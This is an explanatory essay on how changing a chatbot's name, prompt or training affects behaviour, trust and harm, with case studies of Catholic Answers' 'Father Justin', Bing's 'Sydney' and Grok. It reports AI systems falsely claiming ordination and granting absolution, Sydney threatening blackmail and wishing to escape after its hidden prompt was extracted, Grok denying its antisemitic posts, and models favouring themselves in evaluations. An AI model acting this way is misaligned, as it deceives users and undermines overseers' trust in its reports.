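# What changing an AI's name and appearance does to its behavior, to users' trust and to harm

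## What exactly changes when an AI gets a new name or look?

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, which writes text by predicting what should come next. Companies usually give their chatbots a name, and often a portrait, a job title or a uniform. They change these features for commercial reasons, or because a chatbot has caused trouble, as when the makers of a chatbot priest turned the character into a layman. The effect of a change depends on which part of the system the company edits, and different edits can look identical to users.

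### The parts of a chatbot

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers such as Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, train the model at the center of an AI product. During pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents such as news articles, stories and web forums continue, and so learns to imitate the people and characters in them. During post-training, the developer supplies dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the Assistant's replies are closer to what the developer wants. The parameters ordinarily don't change once the product is running. The model writes each reply by continuing a transcript that ends where the Assistant's turn begins.

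That transcript usually opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator (the business that runs the chatbot). The model reads these before the user's messages and any earlier replies. The interface is the app or web page that displays the conversation, with a name at the top and perhaps a small picture beside each reply.

Real products have more layers than this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains how the company wants its models to behave, lists memory, custom instructions and monitoring among them. Some of these layers add text to the model's input, and that text can be grouped with the system prompt. The assistant usually can't observe the interface, and the same document notes that it "can only rely on what's observable in the current interaction."

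A model's persona is the character it presents, including its name, role, manner and backstory. An identity cue is any single sign of who or what the AI is, such as a name, photo, title or white coat.

### Three depths of change

A display-only change puts a new name, avatar, clothing or title on the screen but leaves the model and its instructions as they were, so a designer can make it in minutes.

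A prompt-level change puts the new name, title or role into the model's instructions. For example, the system prompt in Anthropic's *Career coach*, a sample for developers, begins by telling the model that it is an AI career coach named Joe. Renaming Joe means editing one word of that prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends setting a role in the system prompt and says that even a single sentence makes a difference. A name can also reach the model outside the system prompt. In OpenAI's developer documentation, for example, a user's message can include a "name" field alongside its text. To know whether a change is display-only, one therefore has to check what the software sends to the model.

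Retraining goes deeper because the developer changes the model's parameters. Marks and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but included no demonstrations of German replies. When the researchers then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German. Training had linked the name to a behavior, which is more than a cosmetic change.

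### What the model reads

A little notation makes the difference between the depths exact. Let s stand for the system prompt, x for the user's messages and y for the reply. A model does not attach one fixed reply to each input. It assigns probabilities to possible replies, and the software draws one of them:

y ~ P(y | s, x)

The right-hand side means "the probability of y, given s and x". A prompt-level change replaces s with some other prompt s′ and keeps the same P. Retraining replaces P itself. Now let d be the label on the screen. In a display-only change d is not an argument of the distribution, so

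P(y | s, x, d) = P(y | s, x).

If the user types the same words, the new label doesn't change the probability of any reply. This follows from how the system is built, so no experiment could show otherwise unless that design changed.

Users may not type the same words, though. Someone who believes that a doctor is on the other end might describe symptoms differently, or ask a different question. The messages then depend on the label, which one can write as x(d), and the replies that people receive under a given label are an average over what they type:

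P(y | s, d) = Σₓ P(y | s, x) · P(x | d)

The label appears only in the last factor. In a long conversation, the difference can grow or fade, because the model reads each of its replies before writing the next, and the user responds to them too.

The evidence for the two links in this chain comes from separate studies. On the first link, from the label to how people type, *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared customers' messages to human agents with customers' messages to chatbots. The messages to humans scored 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar, but they were no more informative, clear or emotional. A rename would probably have a smaller effect, because a person and a machine differ much more than two names for the same machine.

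The second link runs from the user's typing to the model's output. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found that in real ChatGPT transcripts the model's replies converged strongly on the user's style, well beyond how much people adapt to one another. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) found that tone can also affect accuracy. It put 570 multiple-choice questions to four inexpensive models in seven tones, from flattery to threats. The gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst tone ranged from 1.3 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash to 12.5 in the smaller Flash Lite. But the large gaps came from extreme wording. Between a neutral and a polite question, no model's accuracy changed by much more than two points, and two of the four did slightly worse when the question was polite. For a plain rename, the x(d) path looks real but weak, with no predictable direction.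 It would matter more if the new label changed what people asked about, which neither study tested.

### When the picture reaches the model

Many current models accept images as well as text, and an operator can feed the avatar to the model as a picture of itself. The label is then part of the input, and the argument above no longer applies. *Kiss up, Kick down* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) assigned each of 5,185 fantasy avatars to GPT-4o and to Claude 3 Haiku, both now old models. The models then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. The avatar's appearance had a modest effect on GPT-4o's proposals. It proposed to keep about $63 on average, and about 86 cents more for each extra point of aggressive appearance on a seven-point scale. Clothing alone also changed the output. With other visible features held equal,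 GPT-4o demanded about $2 more when its avatar wore black and about 64 cents less when it wore white.

Pictures seem to convey a persona less fully than text does. Broomfield, Sharma and Kumar (2025), in *A Thousand Words or An Image*, gave five models the same 40 personas as text, as images, and as images with a caption printed on them. The models often overlooked details that only the image carried. On a five-point rating of how well GPT-4o's answers fitted the persona, text earned 3.4, a picture alone just over 3, and a picture with a printed caption 3.9. If that pattern holds in newer models, readable text in an avatar, such as a name badge, would affect the model's behavior more than a visual detail such as a uniform.

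The words in a reply and the picture beside them have separate causes, so a model can also describe itself as wearing clothes when none appear on the screen. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending-machine business that told a customer it was "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie."

### From "Dr. Ana" to "Ana"

A hypothetical health chatbot is called "Dr. Ana", and its system prompt begins "You are Dr. Ana, an experienced family physician." Its maker decides that the title "Dr." is a problem.

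Suppose first that the maker changes only the header, which now reads "Ana". The model still receives the old prompt, so it may well answer "I'm Dr. Ana" when a user asks who is speaking, even though the header no longer includes the title. This answer is a role claim, which is a statement by the AI that it holds a position or license, or an act that only the holder of one may perform. Writing a prescription would be a role claim even if the word "doctor" never appeared. The display-only change has therefore removed one identity cue but has not changed the role claims in the conversation.

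Even if the prompt had never mentioned Ana, the name the model gave might not have matched what it really was. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) catalogs cases in which models misstate their own name or maker when a user asks. Because of such errors, Anthropic offers developers a line they can add to the prompt so that the model identifies itself correctly.

Suppose instead that the maker rewrites the prompt to say, "You are Ana, an assistant that gives general health information." This changes s, so every reply comes from a different distribution. Whether the replies differ enough to matter is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. If a later line still instructs the model to diagnose the user and recommend a dose, the model may keep doing both after "Dr." is deleted.

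Finally, the maker could retrain the model on conversations in which the assistant never claims a license and sends urgent cases to a clinic. Retraining replaces P and could change replies under any name, including "Dr. Ana". It also costs far more than editing a header, and the result needs testing like any other new model. In all three cases, the user might see the same change, from "Dr. Ana" to "Ana".

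### Two routes to harm

Ana's output can be harmful in itself, for instance if it gives a dangerous dose. It can also cause harm through how a user interprets it, for instance if they treat a reasonable guess as a diagnosis. In the notation above, the user's action a depends on both the reply y and the label d, written Q(a | y, d). A display-only change has almost no effect on the first kind of harm but can directly affect the second.

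People who use a model can do much worse than the model does alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study with 1,298 participants, tested three models that are now several generations old on ten medical scenarios. Working alone, the models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that could use any sources it liked. The study did not vary the chatbot's name, so it cannot show that a label would close any of that gap.

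Conversational fluency complicates the second route because it stays the same under a new header. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that people's trust in chatbots comes partly from their conversational form, which can hide uncertainty and errors.

### Trust, reliance and human-likeness

People loosely use "trusting the AI" to mean three different things. One is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, such as feelings, intentions or understanding, to a machine. A human-sounding cue does not always produce it. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) gave 1,256 people a simulated financial adviser and independently varied its name, avatar and writing style. Replacing "bot#156" with "David" left the average rating of human-likeness at about 3.9 out of 7, while a more human writing style raised it by 0.29.

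Trust is a person's attitude toward the AI, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the AI's advice, which they measure by whether the person follows it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and added the standard of appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

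People's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it. They may have little confidence in it but no alternative, as Raees and Papangelis mention. Someone awake at 3 a.m. with a sick child might use Ana for that reason. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites earlier findings that people accept advice despite reservations about the system. Someone else may like Ana very much and still check every dose. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with following the AI's advice at r = 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior (r² = 0.18). A new label that lowers trust scores may therefore change behavior much less than one would expect from the scores.

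### When a relabel counts as a mitigation

A relabel is a mitigation if users come to less harm than they would have under the old label, with everything else the same. Lower trust or reliance does not establish this. Suppose Ana answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and users follow all 100 answers when it is called "Dr. Ana". Under the plain name, they follow 70% of the answers, right and wrong alike. They now act on 14 wrong answers instead of 20, but they also reject 24 correct ones. The plain name therefore reduces harm only if following a wrong answer does more than four times as much damage as ignoring a right one, which is sometimes true in medicine. A label that made users suspicious of the wrong answers in particular would be clearly better, but it is hard to see how a name could do that, since it is the same on every answer.

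Removing "Dr." is an improvement in one respect, because the title was false. Whether it makes anyone safer is a separate question that requires evidence about users. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) separates tests of what a model can produce from tests of how people interact with it, and from studies of its wider effects on society. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) cites critics who warn of "safety-washing" when developers report narrow scores without tying them to effects on real users. If only the displayed name changes, a benchmark that sends the model the same questions before and after will return the same results, apart from chance, so it can't measure how the new name affects the people reading the replies.

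## What happened when a chatbot priest was turned into a layman?

Catholic Answers, a nonprofit near San Diego run by lay Catholics, specializes in explaining and defending the faith. On April 23, 2024, it released an AI character called "Father Justin" to help answer the many questions its staff couldn't get to. About a day later, it turned the priest into a layman. Several journalists questioned the character before the change, after it, or both, so there is a rough record of how its replies differed.

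### From friar to priest

The character began as a Franciscan friar named "Brother Geppetto". The reporter Gina Christian (2024) writes in *Catholic Answers ‘no less resolved’ to use AI after ‘Father Justin’ brouhaha* that the team kept the friar's backdrop, the Basilica of St. Francis in Assisi, when it replaced him with a parish priest. Jon Sorensen, the chief operating officer of Catholic Answers, told The Pillar, a Catholic news site, that the team made the switch because a Franciscan might have seemed to favor one spirituality over another and because parish priests are more common.

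Catholic Answers called its choice of a priest "purposeful" in the launch announcement. It wanted the character to suggest "authoritative yet approachable" answers and to honor real priests, and it was confident that nobody would mistake the character for a human. In *Just “Justin” for Now*, the organization's president, Check (2024), wrote that the priest was there "to convey a quality of knowledge and authority". The priest's collar thus served much the same purpose as "Dr." in a health chatbot's name.

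The chatbot was the organization's first AI project and cost about $10,000 on top of staff time. Sorensen said that thousands of people had tried the app over six months of testing. The developers also gave it questions from callers to the Catholic Answers radio show, and found that its answers differed from the hosts' but were accurate. But people don't call an apologist on the radio to ask for absolution, so those questions wouldn't have tested how the app handled such requests.

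### What testers heard from the priest

Users spoke to Father Justin through a microphone, and an animated figure answered aloud. The chatbot told The Pillar that it had been a priest for 25 years and belonged to the clergy of the Diocese of Assisi. In *Catholic Group Defrocks AI Priest After It Gave Strange Answers*, Al-Sibai reported that it also claimed to live in Assisi and to have felt a calling "from a young age". According to an OSV News report in *America* (2024), Katie Conrad, a professor of English at the University of Kansas, got it to claim that a living bishop had ordained it and that it could hear her confession, absolve her and officiate at her wedding.

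The character also took confessions, though in Catholic teaching only a priest can give absolution, the forgiveness of sins that follows a confession. Religion Unplugged's *What Happens When An AI Avatar Is Given A Priest’s Collar?* describes a user who confessed to anger about "the deployment of AI chatbots in inappropriate places". The character told the user to say the Our Father three times as a penance, then recited the words of absolution. The Pillar's interviewer also made a confession, with the same result.

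However, the character's answers were inconsistent. It told OSV News that it had the authority to forgive sins "as a Catholic priest", but when asked whether it would hear a confession and grant absolution, it declined, saying the sacrament "requires a personal encounter", and recommended a local church.

Other errors had less to do with the character being a priest. When The Pillar asked whether one could baptize a baby with Gatorade in an emergency, the chatbot answered yes, though Christianity Today notes that Church teaching rules this out. One user reported that the character had tacitly approved of her plan to marry her brother.

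Screenshots of these exchanges spread quickly, but they give a poor idea of the app's ordinary answers. The most patient published test, The Lamp's *Electric Priest*, describes about two hours of trying to trip the character up with questions about papal heresy, the Second Vatican Council, abortion, blessings for homosexual couples, and whether someone had assassinated Pope John Paul I. The character flatly rebuked an attempt to draw out sympathy for sedevacantism, the belief that the recent popes are not true popes. *Electric Priest* reports "not a single answer about which I could reasonably complain". In normal conversation, the character was also clear that it couldn't confer sacraments. The article concludes that the people who obtained absolution had simply pressed harder.

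Others judged the app's doctrine similarly. The Pillar's interviewer, who had caught the Gatorade error, said that many of the answers were correct. Catholic News Agency's *Catholic Answers pulls plug on AI priest ‘Father Justin’* (2024) described short, substantive answers when the app understood the question. Sometimes it did not, and the app transcribed "Eucharist" as "caressed" and "Communion" as "commute".

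The priest character was a fairly good reference tool that sometimes acted as a priest. The layman version therefore had little room to improve on its answers to ordinary questions of doctrine.

### The change to "Justin"

Check announced the change on April 24. He wrote that many people had objected to the portrayal of a priest and that the organization did not want the character to distract from the app's purpose. He said it would create a new lay character within about a week, and until then "Fr. Justin" would be "just 'Justin'". By about 5 p.m. Eastern time the character had stopped responding. It returned a few hours later in a button-down shirt.

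Deseret News (2024) reported that within days the chatbot also had a blazer and the title "virtual apologist". A disclaimer described the app as "a fancy search engine" and referred people with personal struggles to their pastor. The disclaimer may not have been new, since Sorensen had said before the change that the team "put disclaimers all over it".

The replies had changed too. When Al-Sibai asked the new version about its past, it said it had never been a priest, a deacon or a bishop. The Lamp's writer went back and asked for a blessing, which Justin said it could not give. The writer then argued that Justin should be able to baptize, because it had agreed that a lay person can perform a baptism and it was now a lay person. Justin refused, saying it was "not a real man, but a virtual assistant".

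Justin gave being software as its reason for refusing to baptize, but this had been equally true of Father Justin. Its new lay status could not justify the refusal, because a layman can baptize.

For its article *Catholic 'media ministry' defrocks AWOL AI priest* (2024), PC Gamer repeated three of the notorious requests. Justin now sent the user to a real priest for confession, said the Church opposed marriage between siblings, and rejected baptism with Gatorade.

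### More than a change of clothes

If only the display had changed, the model should have kept claiming to be ordained. Instead, it denied being a priest. In Al-Sibai's exchange, it also used the new character's title, replying "I am a lay theologian". The title had almost certainly reached the model, so the change was made in the prompt or at a deeper level, as well as to the character's clothes.

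Sorensen's interview, given just before the change, supports this. The Pillar asked whether the staff had developed the life story or the model had made it up on the spot. "Probably a lot of that was written," Sorensen said. He explained that a backstory "helps to create AI guardrails" because a well-developed character is less likely to deviate.

As a guardrail, a detailed clerical biography may well keep a model on Catholic subjects and in a suitable tone, but a model that follows it faithfully will also falsely say that it is a priest. Catholic Answers had to rewrite the biography to remove that claim, and the new one was not entirely true either. The lay theologian told Al-Sibai that it had "dedicated my life to studying and understanding our faith", and in the next sentence that it was an AI. The new biography still gives the software a human past it never had, though this fiction is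 milder than ordination and the admission helps.

The staff were also fixing individual answers. Sorensen said that over the next couple of days they wanted to "fix the holes that people are finding, and probably change the character". Check's statement mentioned deficiencies "which we quickly correct", and he told Gina Christian that the team had been going through the app's log. Catholic Answers has not published the chatbot's instructions from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell which edit produced which improvement.

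### Which failures came with the collar?

The chatbot claimed to be ordained, gave absolution and offered to perform weddings because it was instructed to play a priest. Instructing it to play a lay apologist instead would probably make this behavior rarer but not end it, since a determined user could still ask the lay character to pretend to be a priest.

Here even a display-only change might have helped, because the collar affected what people asked for as well as what the model answered. Users opened with "Bless me father" because they were looking at a priest, and few would say that to a character dressed as a layman. Check wrote that his team "didn't anticipate that someone might seek sacramental absolution from a computer graphic", although they had dressed the graphic as a priest, whose job includes giving absolution. America quotes Gloria Purvis, a Catholic author with a programming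 background, who blamed a lack of "basic testing" and said the developers should have planned for this request.

The Gatorade answer is a different kind of failure. Baptism requires water, so the answer is wrong whether it comes from a priest or a layman, and calling the chatbot a "lay theologian" doesn't give the model that information. Fixing the error takes better source material, a specific instruction or a check on the output. In Catholic terms, it may also be the more dangerous of the two errors, because anyone can baptize in an emergency and a frightened parent could act on the answer without a priest. The chatbot's collar might have made that parent more likely to believe the answer. If so, removing the collar would have reduced the harm, but nobody measured this.

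Approving a marriage between siblings was a plain error of doctrine, but the priest role may also have made the model more likely to help with the ceremony when it should have objected to the marriage. PC Gamer describes logs in which the character explained how to prepare for the wedding, and preparing couples for marriage is part of a parish priest's work.

When PC Gamer tested the chatbot, the Gatorade error had disappeared along with the rest. The staff had most likely fixed it by hand, since it was among the most widely shared mistakes, but chance or a difference in wording could also explain it. In any case, it would be a mistake to credit the new title with the whole improvement.

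Some weaknesses remained after the change. In May 2024 a skeptical blogger tried the lay version, in Freethought Blogs' *Let's chat with Justin, the Catholic apologist AI* (2024). Justin said that the Church's teaching on faith and morals had never changed. It then said that the Doctrine of Discovery, a set of fifteenth-century papal decrees that gave Christian explorers a right to claim lands, had caused moral wrongs and did not reflect current teaching. When the blogger pointed out the conflict, Justin repeated that the teaching had not changed. This is partly an old theological dispute, since Catholic apologists distinguish between changing a doctrine and developing it. But the blogger complained that the app didn't take the objection into account at all, and making the character a layman would not be expected to fix that.

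### How much the case can show

The evidence is thin on nearly every point. About 1,000 people an hour were using the app on the afternoon of April 24, according to Catholic News Agency, but only a handful of exchanges survive, the ones somebody thought worth publishing. Many of those users were trying to make the app fail. Check said the log showed that one person who got it to err had "a substantial background in AI". The screenshots therefore can't show how often an ordinary user would have received a false absolution. The published confessions came from people testing the app, so they aren't evidence that any believer was misled.

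The comparison between the two versions is weaker still, because the testers asked different questions and some pushed harder than others. The priest version had already refused some requests for sacraments, so a refusal from the lay version is weak evidence that the change had an effect. If the priest version absolved half of the people who asked, then even with no change in behavior, a single later tester would have been refused half the time, and three testers in a row would all have been refused one time in eight. Only PC Gamer has published a request for confession made after the change. The evidence on ordination is better, because the priest version told several testers it was ordained and the lay version denied being a priest to both testers who asked. Speech recognition adds more noise, because a strange answer may have been a reasonable answer to a misheard question.

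Asking each version the same questions many times would have removed some of these problems. *FaithfulBench* (2026) now provides a fixed set for Catholic subjects, with 76 scenarios that are each tied to a paragraph of the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching. A test of the change from priest to layman would also need questions about the character's own status and powers. It would have to change the title separately from the clothes, the backstory and the corrected answers, because Catholic Answers changed them all within a few days.

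The lay character remained available after the controversy. In December 2025, Catholic Answers' *Introducing Virtual Apologist Justin* was still offering access codes, with the "fancy search engine" disclaimer and a Spanish option. In March 2026, another page, Catholic Answers' *Artificial Intelligence Justin*, still described the chatbot in the present tense and attributed the rebrand to feedback about the priest character and "some responses". Neither page proves that the app is running in December 2026. Even if it is, outsiders can question only the layman, so a proper comparison would require Catholic Answers to restore the priest's original instructions.

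## Does a model behave differently when only its name changes?

Catholic Answers changed too much at once to show the effect of a new title alone. An experimenter can isolate the effect of a name by changing only the name in the system prompt and sending the same model the same questions hundreds of times. The largest set of such experiments measures how models rate themselves against their rivals.

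### A word game with names

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. Most of the experiments use a word-association task. The model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of strongly positive words ("love", "peace") and strongly negative ones ("hate", "war"), and writes one of the names after each word. Its score is the share of words where it puts its own name after a positive word or the rival's name after a negative one. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

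The researchers first tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 through their public websites. All three models favored themselves, with scores between 87% and 98%. The researchers then repeated the test on GPT-4o through its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. The preference disappeared, with GPT-4o scoring 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini.

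The most likely explanation was the system prompt. On the website, OpenAI's instructions apparently begin by telling the model it is ChatGPT, but the API adds no such line. Without that line, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easily confused about their identity. Both answered Claude 2.0 when the researchers asked which version of Claude they were. The missing line let the researchers vary the name by itself.

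### True names and false names

In Study 3a, Lehr and colleagues added one line to the system prompt that correctly identified each model. In Study 3b, the line instead identified the model as its rival in the comparison. They ran 240 separate queries in each condition. The table gives the share of good and bad words that the model assigned in favor of its true name, with the effect size d in parentheses.

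| Model and comparison | Told its true identity | Told it is the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 94.3% (2.10) | 0.2% (−37.50) |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Claude | 91.2% (1.60) | 0.4% (−26.81) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 98.9% (7.15) | 55.6% (0.13) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Claude | 89.5% (1.42) | 11.8% (−1.51) |

Here d is the distance between the average score and 50%, divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

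d = (M − 0.5) / SD

Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large. The value of −37.5 is so extreme because GPT-4o gave almost the same answer every time. The formula for d implies a standard deviation of only about 0.013. The shares are a better guide to the size of the effect. One line of text moved GPT-4o from favoring GPT on 94% of the words to favoring Gemini on nearly all of them.

The preference did not reverse in one of the four comparisons. When the researchers told Gemini that it was ChatGPT, it showed no significant preference either way. A second version of the task replaced the good and bad words with pronouns such as "I" and "mine" or "they" and "theirs". GPT-4o switched almost completely to the false name, but Gemini, told it was ChatGPT, still matched 44% of the pronouns as if it were Gemini. This suggests that Gemini's preference did not reverse because the false name had only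 about half replaced the true one.

Lehr and colleagues found the same broad pattern in models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families. The models showed self-preference when given their true name, and a false name weakened or reversed that preference.

### A name with no history

A model learns what to associate with a name from the text around it in the training data. "ChatGPT" appears there near praise, complaints, and mentions of its maker and rivals, so using that name in a prompt could bring any of these associations into the reply. If such associations were the only reason a name affected behavior, an invented name should have no effect.

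Lehr and colleagues therefore invented a model called Kingo, which the tested models could not have read about. The shift in preference still appeared. Models told that they were Kingo also strongly preferred Ramp AI, the fictitious company that had supposedly trained it. The effect must therefore come partly from the words "You are", whatever name follows them. A further control supports this, because the instruction "You are not ChatGPT" contains the same name but did not produce the same preference for GPT, and often strengthened the preference for the other model.

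GPT-4o favored OpenAI over Google on 98% of words when told it was ChatGPT and on 10% when told it was Gemini. Preferences were harder to change for names with a strong reputation, and results for the companies' chief executives were more mixed. GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman under either identity, although telling it that it was Gemini widened the gap. Gemini's preference for Pichai over Anthropic's Dario Amodei stayed at 96 or 97% whatever the researchers called the model.

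The study argues that the models weren't merely playing a role, because adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased barely changed the results. That conclusion seems hasty, since a model that plays Gemini fairly is still playing Gemini, and people who try to be fair often favor themselves too. Better evidence comes from a test with no assigned identity, in which both models still paired "me" with good words. This suggests that the models link "me" with "good" before they are given any name, and that the name only determines what "me" refers to.

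### From word games to decisions

Lehr and colleagues tested whether a preference that appears in a word game also affects a model's answers in practical tasks. They posed as three managers seeking advice. The first was hiring a marketing manager, and the candidate's profile included praise for one AI model and a dismissive remark about another. The second was assessing security software built on one of the models, and the third the safety of a medical chatbot for a hospital. The models gave ratings on seven-point scales.

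Under the name ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the GPT-powered medical chatbot 4.77 for safety on average and the Gemini-powered one 4.61. Under the name Gemini, it rated them 4.57 and 5.12. The gap between the two products reversed, shifting by 0.70 points, the largest shift in the 12 comparisons. The average shift was about 0.3 points and the smallest was 0.06. GPT-4o rated the product or candidate linked to its assigned name higher in every comparison, while the Gemini model was less consistent. As before, telling the models to be neutral made little difference.

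A third of a point on a seven-point scale is modest, but it could decide between two close candidates. The result applies most directly to a model judging something connected with its own name. A shop's assistant named after the shop's brand could well rate the brand's products a little too highly, as the Ramp AI result suggests. The experiments give no reason to expect that a model named "Ana" would explain a headache differently from one named "Maria".

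### Plausible identities and obvious fictions

How firmly a model holds on to a new name seems to depend on how believable the name is. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) encountered this question in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* while looking for clear examples of lying. They wrote a system prompt telling Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. If Gemini then introduced itself as Qwen, that might count as a lie, but only if it still "believed" that it was Gemini.

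The researchers found it very difficult to make Gemini give up the Qwen identity. It did so when they presented convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen, or used wording close to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's training). Gemini dropped the role more easily when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" or assigned it a far less plausible or plainly fictional character.

For comparison, the researchers used MASK, an honesty test that puts models into invented situations, such as being a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House. After a MASK prompt, they told the model it could stop roleplaying and asked it about itself, and it almost always answered as Gemini again. They also asked four models to rate how plausible each prompt was in ordinary use, and all four rated the Qwen prompts far more plausible than the MASK prompts. However,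 Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the Qwen prompts much less plausible than both weaker and stronger models did, and the researchers could not explain why.

Smith and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that a plausible identity lasts longer than an obvious fiction, but weaker evidence for their conclusion that the plausible prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. They rejected the simpler explanation, that Gemini was just obeying its system prompt, because "Pretend you are Qwen" worked differently from "You are Qwen". But an obedient model would also treat those prompts differently, because only "Pretend" implies a role that the model can later drop.

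If models keep plausible personas more reliably, then "You are Ana, a health assistant" should hold better than "You are Dr. Ana, an experienced family physician", because a language model can't plausibly have gone to medical school. Smith and colleagues did not test a pair like this, and a model might keep the name Ana but stop claiming to be a physician.

### What a new name leaves alone

Giving a model another model's name doesn't by itself give it that model's habits. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), one model tries to pass as another while a second model questions it. In one published exchange, Claude Opus 4.6 posed as Gemini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught it. The disguise ended with a line of verse about "Claude beneath the veil". This single exchange was chosen because it was interesting, so it doesn't show how often such disguises fail. Claude was also instructed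 to imitate Gemini, which goes well beyond a change of name.

Some habits persist despite instructions much longer than a name. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, starting from an empty one. In each run, the model had no goal, the goal of making itself happier, or the goal of making itself better. The two Claude models declared the work finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in one run out of nine. When a model stopped depended more on the model than on the goal, although Grok-4 was a partial exception. Stroganov did not change any names, but if a paragraph about the purpose of the task has so little effect on this habit, a new name would be unlikely to have more.

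*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) comes closest to a null result for short identity prompts. Eight models answered an 18-item questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Using "You are an AI agent." or "You are a philosopher." as the whole system prompt did not affect scores on any of the four scales. These are roles rather than names, and a role usually carries more information. Some answers did change on a second survey of 42 more specific questions. The changes were smallest for those two prompts and largest for "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes." The effect of an identity seems to come mostly from its content, and a name like Ana has very little content.

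### Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing. Users knew it as Bing, but in its instructions Microsoft called it "Sydney" throughout, told it to introduce itself as Bing, and ordered it not to disclose the alias "Sydney". A user named Kevin Liu got the chatbot to reveal these instructions, and the programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted an extract on his blog. The chatbot's public name differed from the name in its prompt, as with the hypothetical health chatbot whose header reads "Ana" while its prompt still reads "Dr. Ana".

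The chatbot did not follow the order. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reports that it told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that its name was really Sydney, that it was in love with him and that it wanted to escape the search engine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) quotes what appears to be the same chatbot telling a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", and gives this as an example of misalignment because nobody had intended such output.

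Microsoft attributed Bing's strange replies to long sessions and users' tone, not to a second character called Sydney. *The new Bing & Edge*, the company's post on the first week of testing, reports that in sessions of 15 or more questions, users could provoke the chatbot into replies outside its "designed tone". Long sessions could also confuse the model about which question it was answering. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*, the company said the model also sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking. In line with this explanation, Microsoft limited conversations to six turns and let users choose between a precise, a balanced and a creative style. Bing also began to end the conversation when users asked about Sydney.

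Microsoft told The Verge that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Mollman reported that a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Even if they were, they would be weak evidence that the name affected the behavior, because the earlier and later chatbots came from the same company and may have had similar instructions. To isolate the name's effect, Microsoft would have had to replace "Sydney" with another name in the prompt and repeat the same long conversations many times. It doesn't appear to have published such a test.

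The name Sydney may be riskier now than it was then. Thousands of articles and posts have since described a chatbot called Sydney that threatened people and declared its love, and later models have probably trained on many of them. In the Pangolin experiment, written statements about a name were enough to make a model behave as they described. A new chatbot called Sydney could therefore take on some of the behavior the old one was known for, although most training text that mentions Sydney is about the Australian city.

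### MechaHitler

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users' posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The Intercept (2025) reported that over the following days Grok denied that the incident had happened.

xAI's account of Grok's antisemitic posts gives a cause other than the name. In its apology, reprinted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company blamed an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot and said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The update was live for 16 hours and left Grok susceptible to the content of users' posts, including extremist ones. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI said it had run ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed, and had identified three lines as responsible.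 They told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of a post in its reply, and to respond like a human.

None of those three lines contained a name. The chatbot was called Grok before, during and after the 16 hours, so its name can't explain the sudden change in behavior. "MechaHitler" was part of the bad output, and renaming Grok that afternoon would have left the three lines in place.

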